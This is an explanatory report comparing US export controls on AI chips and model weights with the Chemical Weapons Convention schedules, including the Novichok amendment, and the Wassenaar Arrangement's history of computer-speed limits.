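# Control lists and schedules for AI chips, computing clusters and model weights

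## How a control list works and what AI gives it to list

A control list is a published list of items whose transfer or possession a government or treaty regulates, with a technical description of each. Anyone who holds an item that fits a description must, depending on the list, get a licence before exporting it, declare it to inspectors, or give it up. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty that bans chemical weapons, sorts toxic chemicals and their ingredients into three such lists, called schedules. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty states that coordinate their export rules, keeps lists of arms and of dual-use items, which have both civilian uses and military or otherwise dangerous ones.

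The United States began to apply the method to artificial intelligence in October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces dual-use export rules, listed the most powerful AI chips and some of the machines that make them. According to BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the aim was to keep certain foreign military and intelligence services from building advanced AI of their own. That rule would have extended chip licensing to the whole world and added trained AI models to the list. BIS never enforced it, and formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which deals with the newer problem of companies that cannot buy the chips but can rent time on them in another country.

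### One chip through the US system

An American company that wants to sell AI chips to a data centre in China must follow the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS administers. The EAR cover most goods, software and technology that leave the United States, apart from published information and items under another agency's exclusive control. They also cover some foreign-made goods that contain controlled US content or were made using US technology. This matters for chips because factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced ones. Under BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR*, the exporter's duties depend on five facts: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient is involved in.

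The company first classifies its product by comparing it with the entries on the Commerce Control List. It can do this itself or ask BIS, which must answer, but a wrong classification does not excuse exporting an item without a required licence. Anything subject to the regulations that fits no entry is classified as EAR99, and most such goods can be exported without a licence.

Every entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The one for AI chips is 3A090, and BIS's *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart* explains what each character means.

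| Character | Meaning in 3A090 |
|---|---|
| 3 | Category 3, electronics (there are ten categories, 0 to 9) |
| A | Equipment, assemblies and components (B is test and production equipment, C materials, D software, E technology) |
| 0 | The 000–099 series, for national security |
| 9 | By the pattern of BIS's example 2A290, a control the United States applies on its own |
| 0 | Serial number |

A letter after the code, as in 3A090.a, identifies a paragraph of the entry. The code classifies an item but does not always show the legal reason for its control. The first 0 in 3A090 places AI chips under national security, but their licence requirement is in section 742.6 of the regulations, among the controls for regional stability. The 2025 entry for trained models was coded 4E091, which means BIS classified them under computers, as technology rather than software.

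Next the company checks the reason for control against the destination. For most entries it uses the Country Chart, a table with a row for each country and columns for each reason, where an X means that the exporter needs a licence unless an exception applies. BIS gives the example of an invented entry, 2A000, and an item worth $10,000 going to Chad. The entry carries national security, nuclear and anti-terrorism controls, but the nuclear control covers only paragraph b and the item falls under paragraph a. Chad has an X under national security and none under anti-terrorism, and a single X is enough to require a licence. The entry's exception for low-value shipments stops at $5,000, so it does not apply, but the exporter can use a second exception if the shipment meets its conditions.

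The chart does not apply to AI chips, because section 742.6 lists their destinations directly. Since 19 November 2026, these have been the countries in BIS's groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, plus Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster. Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS added the five named countries because it sees a high risk that buyers there will pass chips on, but buyers with a US headquarters or parent are exempt from the new licence requirement if the exporter reports the sale. Since November 2023, a licence requirement has also applied to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Group D:5 or Macau, even when they take delivery elsewhere (BIS, 2026).

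If no exception fits, the company applies for a licence, and its prospects depend heavily on the review policy for that item and destination. Under a presumption of approval, officials grant the licence unless they find a reason not to, and under a presumption of denial, they refuse it unless they find a reason to grant it. Case-by-case review starts with no official presumption. More than one of these policies can apply to the same country. Under the May 2024 text of its national security policy, for example, BIS generally approved exports to China of items for civil users and civil uses, but presumed denial for items that would contribute materially to weapons.

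Officials can also change how they review licence applications without changing the list entry. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China and Macau of certain chips in the class of Nvidia's H200. Under its conditions, the buyer had to screen out unauthorised remote users, an independent laboratory had to test every shipment before it left the United States, and the applicant had to list remote users with ties to any of eight countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The chips' code on the list stayed the same, so the list alone does not show this change.

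### Four ways to define what is controlled

A control can describe its target by a measurable parameter, by name, by end use or end user, or by stated purpose. Most working rules combine these methods.

A parameter is a number that someone can check, such as a purity, a size or a speed. For AI chips the main one is Total Processing Performance (TPP), a score that BIS computes from a chip's speed and the length of the numbers it handles. An exporter can read a parameter off a data sheet, and an inspector can test a sample, without knowing anything about the buyer. But a manufacturer can also design a product to fall slightly under the listed limit.

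If a control names an item, nobody has to measure it. A treaty can name a chemical, and in June 2026 the US government named two families of AI models, Mythos and Fable, in a letter to their developer, Anthropic. The exporter and the inspector only have to recognise the product. But a successor or near copy with another name isn't covered until someone adds it.

End-use controls depend on how the buyer will use an item. BIS gives the example of a rule under which an exporter needs a licence for any item subject to the regulations, even an ordinary pump, if the exporter knows it will be used to make chemical or biological weapons. These rules apply to EAR99 goods as much as to listed ones, and licence exceptions seldom override them. The exporter has to investigate the customer, which under the November 2026 rule includes tracing direct and indirect ownership. An inspector's job is harder,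 because it requires evidence of what the exporter knew and what the buyer did after delivery.

Stated purpose, which is easily confused with end use, is what the maker intends a product for, not what a particular buyer does with it. Entry 2B992 of the US list, for instance, covers certain machine tools "for generating optical quality surfaces". Under the chip rules, according to Morrison Foerster, factories that make or package certain advanced chips for designers without approved status must presume that the chips fall under 3A090.a and that the designer designed or marketed them for data centres. An exporter can determine a product's stated purpose from design files and sales material, and an inspector can read the same documents. However, a company can change its sales material without changing the chip.

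The November 2026 rule combines three of the four. It covers chips that meet the parameters of a listed entry when the exporter knows they will go to a data centre that supplies more than a fixed amount of computing power to companies from Group D:5 or Macau. It exempts "commercial recommender systems" such as those of online shops.

Control lists appeal to exporters and enforcement officers because they rely on parameters and names. An exporter can learn its obligations before it signs a contract, often without calling a lawyer. An enforcement officer can use the object and its destination to show that a shipment needed a licence, without proving what anyone intended (although a criminal case will usually need more). Congress sought similar qualities in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the regulations, which calls for rules that are "transparent, predictable, and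 timely". But a list treats every buyer of a listed item in a given country alike, whether a hospital or a weapons laboratory. It also does not restrict sales of unlisted items to dangerous buyers, which is why end-use rules exist.

BIS can also act faster, though less predictably, by sending a company an is-informed letter. In it, BIS notifies the company that a specific export, or any export of specified items to a certain user, needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk of diversion to a forbidden use. The letter does not change the public list and binds only its recipient, so a competitor with an equivalent product has no new duty and may not know that the letter exists.

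The legal scope of such a letter is unsettled. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, traces the Anthropic letter to two legal grounds. The first is a power in the 2018 Act to set interim controls on emerging technologies. The second is a rule on military-intelligence uses in particular countries, which is a poor fit for a letter that covered every foreign person in the world. The firm suggests a more public alternative, the 0Y521 series, where BIS can place an item temporarily while it decides on a permanent entry. A letter only has to name the product, but using the series for AI models would require officials to first identify the technical parameters that worry them. They may not be able to do that for a new kind of product.

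### The AI items

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. Before training, its output is close to meaningless. During training, developers feed it data and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights until the output improves. Running the trained model to answer a user is called inference. The same chips can do both, so no one can tell from a chip's description whether its owner plans to use it for training or inference.

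Both consist almost entirely of arithmetic. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition or multiplication of numbers that can have a fractional part. The number of FLOP measures the amount of computation, and FLOP per second measures its speed. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number. Arithmetic with 8-bit numbers is less precise than with 16-bit numbers, but chips generally do it faster, so a speed means little without the bit length.

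The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Nvidia's H100, a chip often used for comparison, performs just under 10^15 16-bit FLOP per second, so a thousand of them at full speed would reach that total in about 117 days, and ten thousand in less than twelve. Real training runs are slower because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. The owner of a modest cluster can therefore stay under a limit on speed and still exceed a limit on total computation by running the cluster for longer.

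Six things along the way from chip factory to finished model could go on a list.

| Item | Physical? | Countable? | Copyable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip | Yes | Yes, one by one | Not without an advanced factory |
| Chipmaking machines and process | The machines are; the know-how is not | Machines, yes | Know-how, yes; machines, with great difficulty |
| Cluster: many chips networked to work as one | Yes | Yes, by adding up its chips | No |
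| Rented access to chips | No, the hardware stays where it is | In hours of chip time, from the provider's records | No, but a customer can split it among providers |
| Training run | An event on physical machines | In FLOP, mostly from the developer's own figures | Repeatable, given the data, code and chips |
| Model weights | No, a computer file | Barely: nobody can be sure how many copies exist | Yes, at almost no cost |

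The table largely explains why governments began with chips. Ansari gives the usual case for regulating computing power: it is detectable, because large training runs need buildings and a great deal of electricity; excludable, because a seller can refuse to supply the hardware; and quantifiable, because operations can be counted. Data, algorithms and finished models do worse on all three. But these are properties of chips at the point of sale. As Ansari also points out, the export rules depend on someone being able to check how a buyer uses the chips afterwards, notice when the chips move on through a third country, and stop a buyer from pooling weaker chips or renting stronger ones. The rules provide no way to do these things.

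For items lower down the table, regulators have more to define before they can list anything. A cluster needs a boundary, so in the November 2026 rule BIS had to define "linked data centers" to stop operators from splitting one large facility into several small ones on paper. Rented access also raises a legal problem. According to Mayer Brown, BIS said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export when no technology or source code is transferred. The November rule does not address that question, because it applies the licence to the hardware that goes into the data centre.

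Model weights are the hardest case for a control list. BIS argued in 2025 that weights are worth stealing because they require expensive training, while a model's architecture and code are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct. Anyone who copies the weights gets the trained model without needing the chips to train it.

Any proposed entry for one of these items must separate dangerous items from ordinary ones and keep doing so over time. A description that is too broad causes over-capture, such as requiring a games company to get a licence for a harmless graphics chip. If the description is too narrow, the result is under-capture, and buyers can get what the rule was meant to withhold by ordering the next model down. According to Ansari, the training compute behind leading systems doubles roughly every six months. At that rate, a fixed threshold that only the largest model reaches today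 will, in two years, be one-sixteenth of the training compute of the largest model at that time.

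## Chemical weapons schedules: listing by structure, use and tonnage

The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention faced both of these difficulties. Many ingredients of poison gas are also ordinary industrial chemicals, and a laboratory can always invent an unlisted poison. To cover new poisons, the Convention bans any toxic chemical that someone makes, keeps or uses as a weapon, listed or not. Under that ban, the schedules determine which chemicals governments must limit, declare or open to inspection by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's agency in The Hague.

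### What puts a chemical in each schedule

The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the consolidated treaty text, contains guidelines that governments must consider when they assign a chemical to a schedule. Schedule 1 is for chemicals that have little or no peaceful use and that a state has developed, stockpiled or used as weapons. A chemical can also qualify because it is lethal enough to serve as a weapon, closely resembles a listed agent, or needs only one more production step to become one. Schedule 1 includes mustard gas, the nerve agents sarin and VX, and ricin, a poison from castor beans.

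Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk, as poisons or as ingredients of weapons, and that industry does not produce in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 has similar tests of danger, but industry may produce these chemicals on a large scale. Phosgene killed many soldiers in the First World War but is in Schedule 3 because chemical companies make it in bulk. The ingredients of one weapon can therefore fall in different tiers. OPCW's *Guide to Schedules* (2018) lists mustard gas in Schedule 1 and its precursors thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride in Schedules 2 and 3, respectively.

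The Convention's Verification Annex sets quantities for each tier and adds a fourth tier for unscheduled "discrete organic chemicals". This term covers roughly any identifiable carbon compound.

| Tier | Civilian production | A site must declare | Inspectors may visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Little or none | Any production, except in research or medical laboratories that make under 100 g a year | Every declared facility |
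| Schedule 2 | Not large | Over 1 kg a year of BZ (an incapacitating agent), 100 kg of another toxic chemical or 1 tonne of a precursor | Over 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | May be large | Over 30 tonnes a year | Over 200 tonnes |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals | Ordinary industry | Over 200 tonnes a year in total, or 30 tonnes at one plant of a chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Over 200 tonnes, by either measure |

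Only Schedule 1 limits how much a state may hold. The limit is one tonne for all Schedule 1 chemicals combined, and the state may hold them only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection against chemical weapons. If it produces them, it must do so mainly at one small facility, where no reaction vessel may exceed 100 litres. It may send them only to other member states, and both governments must notify the OPCW 30 days before each transfer. In 1999 governments relaxed that notice period for medical shipments of up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison.

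A company may make any quantity of a Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 chemical, but larger quantities bring more duties. These duties cover production, processing and consumption for Schedule 2, but only production for Schedule 3. Trade rules are also stricter for Schedule 2. States may trade Schedule 2 chemicals only with other members, but may sell Schedule 3 chemicals to a non-member that certifies their end use.

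The OPCW picks Schedule 3 and unscheduled sites for inspection at random. It also limits the burden by capping the yearly number of these inspections in each country at three plus 5 per cent of the country's declared sites, or 20 if that is lower. A country with 100 such sites therefore receives at most eight inspections a year. At unscheduled sites, inspectors mainly check that nobody is using equipment meant for something else to make Schedule 1 chemicals.

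A schedule thus combines a chemical's identity, a judgement about its civilian use and a quantity. A chemist can determine the identity, and a company's records can establish the quantity. Governments judge civilian use once, when they assign a chemical to a schedule, so that inspectors don't have to repeat the judgement at every factory.

### One line, thousands of molecules

The first entry of Schedule 1 reads "O-Alkyl (≤C10, incl. cycloalkyl) alkyl (Me, Et, n-Pr or i-Pr)-phosphonofluoridates". The last word specifies the core of the molecule, a phosphorus atom bonded to one fluorine atom and two oxygen atoms. The rest describes two places where the molecule may vary. One of the oxygen atoms carries an alkyl group, which contains only carbon and hydrogen and here has up to ten carbon atoms in a straight chain, branched chain or ring. The phosphorus atom carries a smaller alkyl group, which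 must be methyl, ethyl or one of the two forms of propyl.

Sarin has an isopropyl group on the oxygen and a methyl group on the phosphorus. Soman, another nerve agent, has the same methyl group but a six-carbon group on the oxygen. The same entry covers both and names them only as examples.

Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, counts 879 alkyl groups that have one to ten carbon atoms and no rings. With four choices at the other position, the sarin entry covers 879 × 4 = 3,516 molecules, and rings add more. By comparison, OPCW's *Handbook on Chemicals* (2024) lists 2,236 chemicals that states declared under all three schedules between 1997 and the end of 2023. Most of the molecules in the sarin family have probably never been made, but any that a chemist makes for the first time is already a Schedule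 1 chemical, without a new decision by governments.

A small change can take a molecule out of the family. Replacing the fluorine in sarin with chlorine gives chlorosarin, which is outside the family, and the drafters listed it separately by name as a precursor. Adding an eleventh carbon atom on the oxygen side also takes a molecule out of the family, but it then falls into a much wider one in Schedule 2, which covers nearly every chemical with a methyl, ethyl or propyl group as the only carbon attached to a phosphorus atom. The one-tonne national ceiling no longer applies, but the holder must still declare production above one tonne. The Schedule 2 family would also have included fonofos, a pesticide, so the drafters exempted it by name.

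Exporters and customs officers often identify a chemical by the registry number that the Chemical Abstracts Service assigns it. OPCW's *The "Science for Diplomats" Annex on Chemicals* (2019) includes advice from the agency's scientific advisers not to rely on these numbers alone. Versions of a scheduled molecule with heavier isotopes, or with the same atoms arranged as a mirror image, may have a different number or none, but the advisers still consider them scheduled.

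Software can do much of this matching. *Leveraging Cheminformatics to Bolster the Control of Chemical Warfare* (Costanzi, 2021) proposed a tool that turns a name or registry number into a chemical structure and checks it against a database of the lists. Costanzi suggested starting from commercial software written for drug companies, which had a similar problem with controlled narcotics. Stimson Center's *The Nonproliferation Cheminformatics Compliance Tool (NCCT) Proof-of-Concept* describes the prototype that followed. Its database holds the structures of every chemical and family on eight control lists, and it runs inside a commercial desktop program. Costanzi has since built a web application, CMF-CW, according to American University, where he teaches.

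Kelle pointed out in 2022 that a chemist can compare a structure with a family formula fairly easily, but many of the officials who enforce the Convention are not chemists. States had also not worked out how to evaluate software that makes this comparison and accept it for official use. Such software can only determine whether a molecule fits an entry, so it gives no warning about a dangerous molecule that fits none.

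### The Novichok amendment

"Novichok", Russian for "newcomer", is a name for several families of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) explains that Western governments knew of them by the 1990s but kept them out of the negotiations for fear of exposing intelligence sources and advertising a new class of weapon to anyone who wanted one. A former Soviet chemist, Vil Mirzayanov, published the structures in a book in the late 2000s. The OPCW's scientific advisers considered the subject in 2011 but had no information they could verify, and the schedules stayed unchanged.

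On 4 March 2018, a Novichok nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. That summer Dawn Sturgess, who lived nearby, died after spraying her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the same nerve agent. Britain accused Russia, which denied involvement.

Within weeks several governments, including Russia's, were asking OPCW's staff to prepare a change to the schedules. Kelle notes that they had not fully understood the procedure, which requires a member state to make the formal proposal. No state did so until more than seven months after the attack, when the United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted a joint proposal. OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) dates the proposal to 16 October 2018.

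Article XV of the Convention treats a change to the schedules as a technical matter, so national parliaments do not have to ratify it. An amendment to the treaty's main text is much harder to pass, because one negative vote defeats it. The procedure for schedules has a time limit at almost every stage.

| Step | Limit in Article XV | The joint proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Director-General evaluates the proposal | 60 days from receipt | 59 days, to 14 December 2018 |
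| Executive Council recommends approval or rejection | 90 days from receipt | 90 days, to 14 January 2019 |
| Member states may object | 90 days from the recommendation | Russia objected after 85 days, on 9 April 2019 |
| If a state objects, the Conference of all members decides | At its next session | 232 days later, on 27 November 2019 |
| The change takes effect | 180 days after notification, unless the Council or Conference sets another period | 193 days after the decision, on 7 June 2020 |

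The change took effect 600 days after the joint proposal and 27 months after the attack in Salisbury. If no state had objected, it could have taken effect in October 2019, about eight months earlier.

Russia had meanwhile submitted a rival package of five elements on 30 November 2018, and much of the dispute was about how broadly to define the families. The joint proposal described two families, each with four variable positions open to groups of up to ten carbon atoms. For such a family, Kelle counts 880 options at each of two positions (879 groups or a single hydrogen atom) and 386,760 different pairs for the other two, which are interchangeable. Multiplying these gives about 300 billion molecules per family, not counting rings. Russia's version of the same two families allowed only one or two carbon atoms at each position and covered seven molecules in total.

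Critics of the joint proposal, chiefly Russia, objected that such a wide family might include chemicals of fairly low toxicity. It probably did, but OPCW's advisers had found no commercial source or current use for any of the chemicals, so listing too many would burden almost nobody. According to Costanzi and Koblentz, BIS asked the public in August 2019 how the proposed additions would affect legitimate commercial work.

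The Executive Council rejected Russia's package in February 2019 because members could not agree on its fifth element, a group of 14 chemicals. OPCW's staff had found that these did not meet the guidelines for Schedule 1. Russia dropped them in September, and in November the Conference adopted the joint proposal and the rest of Russia's by consensus. OPCW's *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) merged the two proposals into four new entries. Two cover the broad Novichok families, one covers a single further Novichok, and one covers carbamates, a different class of nerve poison that the United States had researched in the Cold War but never made into weapons. These were the first changes to the schedules since the Convention came into force in 1997.

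In April 2020, before the change took effect, Costanzi and Koblentz warned that anyone could evade the entry for a single Novichok by making a close relative of that molecule, and they urged governments to schedule the whole family. That August, an attacker used another Novichok on Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader. The OPCW reported that the chemical shared features with two of the new entries but fell under neither. Kelle takes this as proof that no list will ever be complete, however long and sophisticated. The case also supports defining families broadly when their members have no commercial use.

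### Molecules, chips and weights

Sarin is as poisonous now as it was in 1993, so its place in Schedule 1 needs no revision. The chemical list becomes outdated mainly when somebody invents or reveals a new agent. An H100 will likewise always have a TPP of about 15,824, but governments restrict a chip because of the advantage it gives its owner over others. That advantage depends on which other chips exist, how many chips the owner has and how well programmers can use them, so a list entry can become unnecessary or more important even if the chip hasn't changed.

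Chips can also be pooled, whereas a harmless solvent does not become a nerve agent in any quantity. If the connections between them are fast enough, many weaker chips can do much of the computing of a smaller number of strong ones. A buyer restricted to chips just below a performance limit may therefore only need to buy more of them.

Officials also could not copy the breadth of the Novichok entries. Diplomats could list hundreds of billions of molecules because no company sold any of them, but an equally broad description of chips would include products that businesses and universities buy every day. Under the Convention's guidelines, AI chips would belong near phosgene in Schedule 3, among goods that can be dangerous if misused but that industry makes in bulk for ordinary customers. Companies may produce Schedule 3 chemicals without limit and sell them abroad, so the comparison gives little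 support for treating chips like nerve agents.

Model weights are harder to list by structure. A computer can confirm that two files are identical, but a little more training changes the weights, and the altered model may behave almost exactly as before. Chemists can define families of molecules by a shared core because such molecules often have similar effects, but nobody has a comparable rule for weights. Two models trained separately can have much the same abilities even if their weights bear no resemblance to each other.

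Tracking or capping quantity does not help with weights either. An inspector who compares how much thiodiglycol a plant bought with how much it used will find a shortfall if some was stolen, but copying a set of weights leaves no shortfall. Allowing only one copy of the weights would also do little to limit harm, whereas a one-tonne ceiling does limit the harm that a stock of sarin can do.

A defender of the analogy can reply that only part of the Convention depends on chemicals having a fixed identity. In the lower tiers, obligations depend largely on quantity. The tier for unscheduled chemicals lists no specific molecules and covers factories by their output, because of what their equipment might make. A rule for computing clusters could have the same form. Operators would declare any cluster whose aggregate TPP, summed over all its chips, exceeded a threshold. Inspectors would visit only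 clusters above a higher threshold, choosing sites at random within an annual cap. Small users would be exempt, as are laboratories that make less than 100 grams. Some proposed AI treaties contain similar tiers.

This is a good reply for chips and clusters, and it helps a little even with weights, since running many copies of a large model takes many chips. But the numbers would be hard to keep current. A tonne of a precursor makes as much poison today as it did in 1997, and none of the changes in OPCW's consolidated text alters the tonnages for declaration or inspection. Computing thresholds would need regular revision. Ansari estimates that the training compute behind leading systems doubles every six months, which means it grows almost tenfold in the 600 days that the Novichok amendment took. In Schedule 2, the tonnage that makes a site subject to inspection is ten times the tonnage that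 must be declared.

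## The Wassenaar Arrangement and the long record of computer-speed limits

Since the Cold War, governments have limited exports of fast computers using a numerical measure of speed, and they have repeatedly had to raise the limit as ordinary machines reached it. These limits are the closest precedent for AI chips in any control list. Much of this history took place under the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members agree on common lists and then write them into national law.

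### A common list without a treaty

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). They closed it in 1994, and two years later 33 states founded the Wassenaar Arrangement as its successor, according to *General Debate Statement* (Molnár, 2026), a speech by the head of the Arrangement's secretariat. The Arrangement has 42 members, including the former Soviet republics Russia and Ukraine, according to its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). China is not a member.

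Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed in its founding text (1996) to control every item on the arms and dual-use lists. The World Trade Organization notes that this commitment is political rather than legal. Each government applies the lists through its own licensing system, so a listing commits members to require a licence but not to refuse one. Members report certain refusals to one another, which helps a government notice when a buyer whose purchase was blocked elsewhere approaches its exporters.

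Members revise the lists every year. They normally meet once a year, usually in December, and decide by consensus, according to *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). Any one member can therefore block a change, whereas under the Chemical Weapons Convention an objection from one state only sends a change in the schedules to the full Conference.

The dual-use list has tiers, somewhat like the schedules. Its more important items are also on a Sensitive List, and the most important of those are on a Very Sensitive List. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Compendium of Best Practice Documents* (2018) gives non-binding advice for each tier. A government may issue a general licence for ordinary and Sensitive items that covers unlimited shipments to a group of countries. It should judge each sale of Very Sensitive items separately, and it may visit the buyer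 beforehand or require a promise not to re-export.

Besides physical goods, the lists cover technology "required" to develop, produce or use a listed item, and this technology stays controlled even when it could also be applied to an unlisted product. For unlisted goods, members agreed in 2003 to require a licence if the authorities tell an exporter that a shipment to a country under an arms embargo may have a military end use. This resembles an is-informed letter but applies to fewer destinations.

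### What makes an item listable

The Compendium also contains the criteria for choosing dual-use items. An item must first be a major or key element in a country's ability to develop, produce, use or improve military capabilities. Members should then consider:

- whether states outside the Arrangement can supply it (its "foreign availability")
- whether governments can effectively control its export
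- whether they can specify it clearly and objectively
- whether another export control regime already covers it

Under these criteria, an item can be listed if it contributes substantially to military power, buyers cannot easily get it elsewhere, and officials can both recognise it from a written description and stop it from leaving the country. An item on another regime's list should normally stay off this one. *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement* (Evans, 2009) treats much of this as assumption, arguing that international export control assumes governments can know whom to control, can control the movement of technology and can define the items.

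BIS's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) shows how members apply the criteria. They removed certain silicone fluids after market research found that countries outside the Arrangement had learned to make them or acquired the expertise to do so. They also removed data on four manufacturing processes, which had been listed unchanged since 1996 even as makers of cars and golf clubs came to use them. For one kind of laser, they raised the power limit from 15 to 25 watts because stronger ones were on sale in non-member countries.

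The criteria barely address over-capture. None of them measures how much ordinary trade an entry would affect, although foreign availability often rises with commercial use. Only the guidance for the Sensitive List includes an instruction to leave out general commercial materials and components. The criteria also set no thresholds, so members can disagree about how much foreign supply justifies removing an item.

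An AI chip is easy to specify clearly, since an engineer can calculate its speed. Its foreign availability depends on what companies in non-member countries, most importantly China, can make. Exports of model weights are harder to control than exports of chips, because a file can cross a border without passing a customs officer. The long dispute over computers was also about foreign availability and whether governments could still control exports.

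### Millions of theoretical operations per second

For more than a decade before 2006, governments rated computers by Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The calculation started with each processor's peak rate for various kinds of arithmetic. The assessor multiplied each rate by a factor for word length, another name for bit length:

word-length factor = 1/3 + (bits ÷ 96)

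A 64-bit operation counted in full, a 32-bit one as two-thirds and a 16-bit one as half. The assessor took the processor's best result and added the other processors in the machine at a reduced weight that depended on whether they shared memory and how fast the links between them were.

The formula gave generous credit for operations on short numbers. A processor that could do four times as many 16-bit as 64-bit operations in a second scored twice as high on the 16-bit ones. This mattered little while few processors could work faster on short numbers, but makers of cheap chips then added this feature to speed up sound and video.

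A computer's score determined whether it was on the list. A second set of limits, which varied by destination, determined which listed computers an American exporter could ship without applying for a licence. In January 1996 the government divided the world into four tiers, according to *Export Controls* (1998) by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO). Most of the argument was about Tier 3, which included China, India and Russia. The table gives the main limits, with the later Tier 3 increases dated by their announcement.

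| Date | Limit | What it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones | Licences for Tier 3 |
| 1998 | 2,000 MTOPS, up from 260 | National security entry on the US list |
| July 1999 | 6,500 military, 12,300 civilian | Licences for Tier 3 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 military, 20,000 civilian | Licences for Tier 3 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | Licences for Tier 3 |
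| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | Licences for Tier 3 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | Licences for Tier 3 |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops (WT) | Entry 4A003, under a new formula |
| Early 2023 | 29 WT | Entry 4A003 |
| 14 March 2023 | 70 WT | Entry 4A003 |

The civilian limit for Tier 3 rose 27-fold in the six years to January 2002, doubling about every 15 months. After 2006, the limit in the new unit doubled about every two and a half years.

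Consumer products reached the limits anyway. Apple's Power Mac G4 desktop computer was too fast for unrestricted export to Tier 3 countries when it launched in 1999, because a higher limit announced that July had not yet taken effect. Apple advertised the restriction in a commercial that showed tanks guarding the machine. The next year, Japan's trade ministry put export conditions on Sony's PlayStation 2 games console out of concern that its graphics hardware could help guide missiles.

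Some US limits were far more outdated than the one that stopped Apple. BIS's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) mentions an anti-terrorism entry that began at 6 MTOPS, about the speed of the Intel 386, a personal computer processor from the 1980s. It also corrects a procedural rule that still had a 500 MTOPS limit, which officials had repeatedly overlooked when they raised the main limit. By then, BIS was getting many questions about export law from people who merely owned a personal computer.

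### A threshold between two bounds

At Stanford University, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, developed a test under which a computer-speed limit is defensible only if it lies between two bounds. The lower bound is the performance of the fastest computers that governments can no longer keep from foreign buyers. The upper bound is the lowest performance that some important military application needs.

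A limit below the lower bound loses exporters sales without denying anyone a computer, since buyers can get an equivalent machine from another seller or through a middleman. If the limit is above the upper bound, it allows sales of the machines that the application requires. If the lower bound rises past the upper one, no limit can protect that application, though governments may still be able to protect a more demanding one with a higher limit.

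*High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, a 1998 follow-up, restated and re-examined the three premises behind the test. The first is that some important security problems can't be solved properly without a fast computer. The second is that at least one country of concern has the scientific and military means to work on those problems. The third is that fast computers have features that make it possible to control them. If any of these premises is false, there should be no threshold.

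According to GAO's 1998 summary, the Stanford researchers thought that control below 7,000 MTOPS would be too expensive, increasingly ineffective and an unreasonable burden on the computer industry, and would damage the credibility of export controls in general. They found national security applications at about 7,000 MTOPS and at 10,000 or above. That left a narrow range for a useful limit, and the government set its 1996 limit for civilian buyers in Tier 3 at the bottom of it. On its page for *Building on the Basics*, Georgia Tech says the study supplied much of the basis for the policy that President Clinton announced in October 1995.

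A given calculation, such as a weapon simulation, needs roughly the same amount of computing each year, or less if programmers find a better method. The speed of computers on general sale, however, rises every year. The range between the two bounds therefore closes from below, and an agency that keeps raising its limit to stay ahead of the market will eventually set it above the level needed for the application it meant to control.

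### GAO's objections, and computers in clusters

By 1998 the Commerce Department was making this argument about the market. William Reinsch, the official in charge of dual-use export controls, told a Senate subcommittee that rapid technological progress had undercut the control of high-performance computers, "like it or not" (*Testimony of William A. Reinsch*, 1998). The increases in the table followed over the next few years.

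GAO repeatedly found that the government had not justified its computer-speed limits. GAO wrote that it could not assess the reasons for the July 1999 limits because officials had based them on computers being "widely available" or "uncontrollable" without clearly defining either term. The largest increase of the next year and a half was to 85,000 MTOPS. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) found that the President's report on that increase had not covered all the military uses of computers at the new level or assessed their effect on national security. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) made a similar criticism of the increase to 190,000 MTOPS, for which the official justification focused on availability. The government kept estimating the lower bound in the Stanford test but neglected the upper one.

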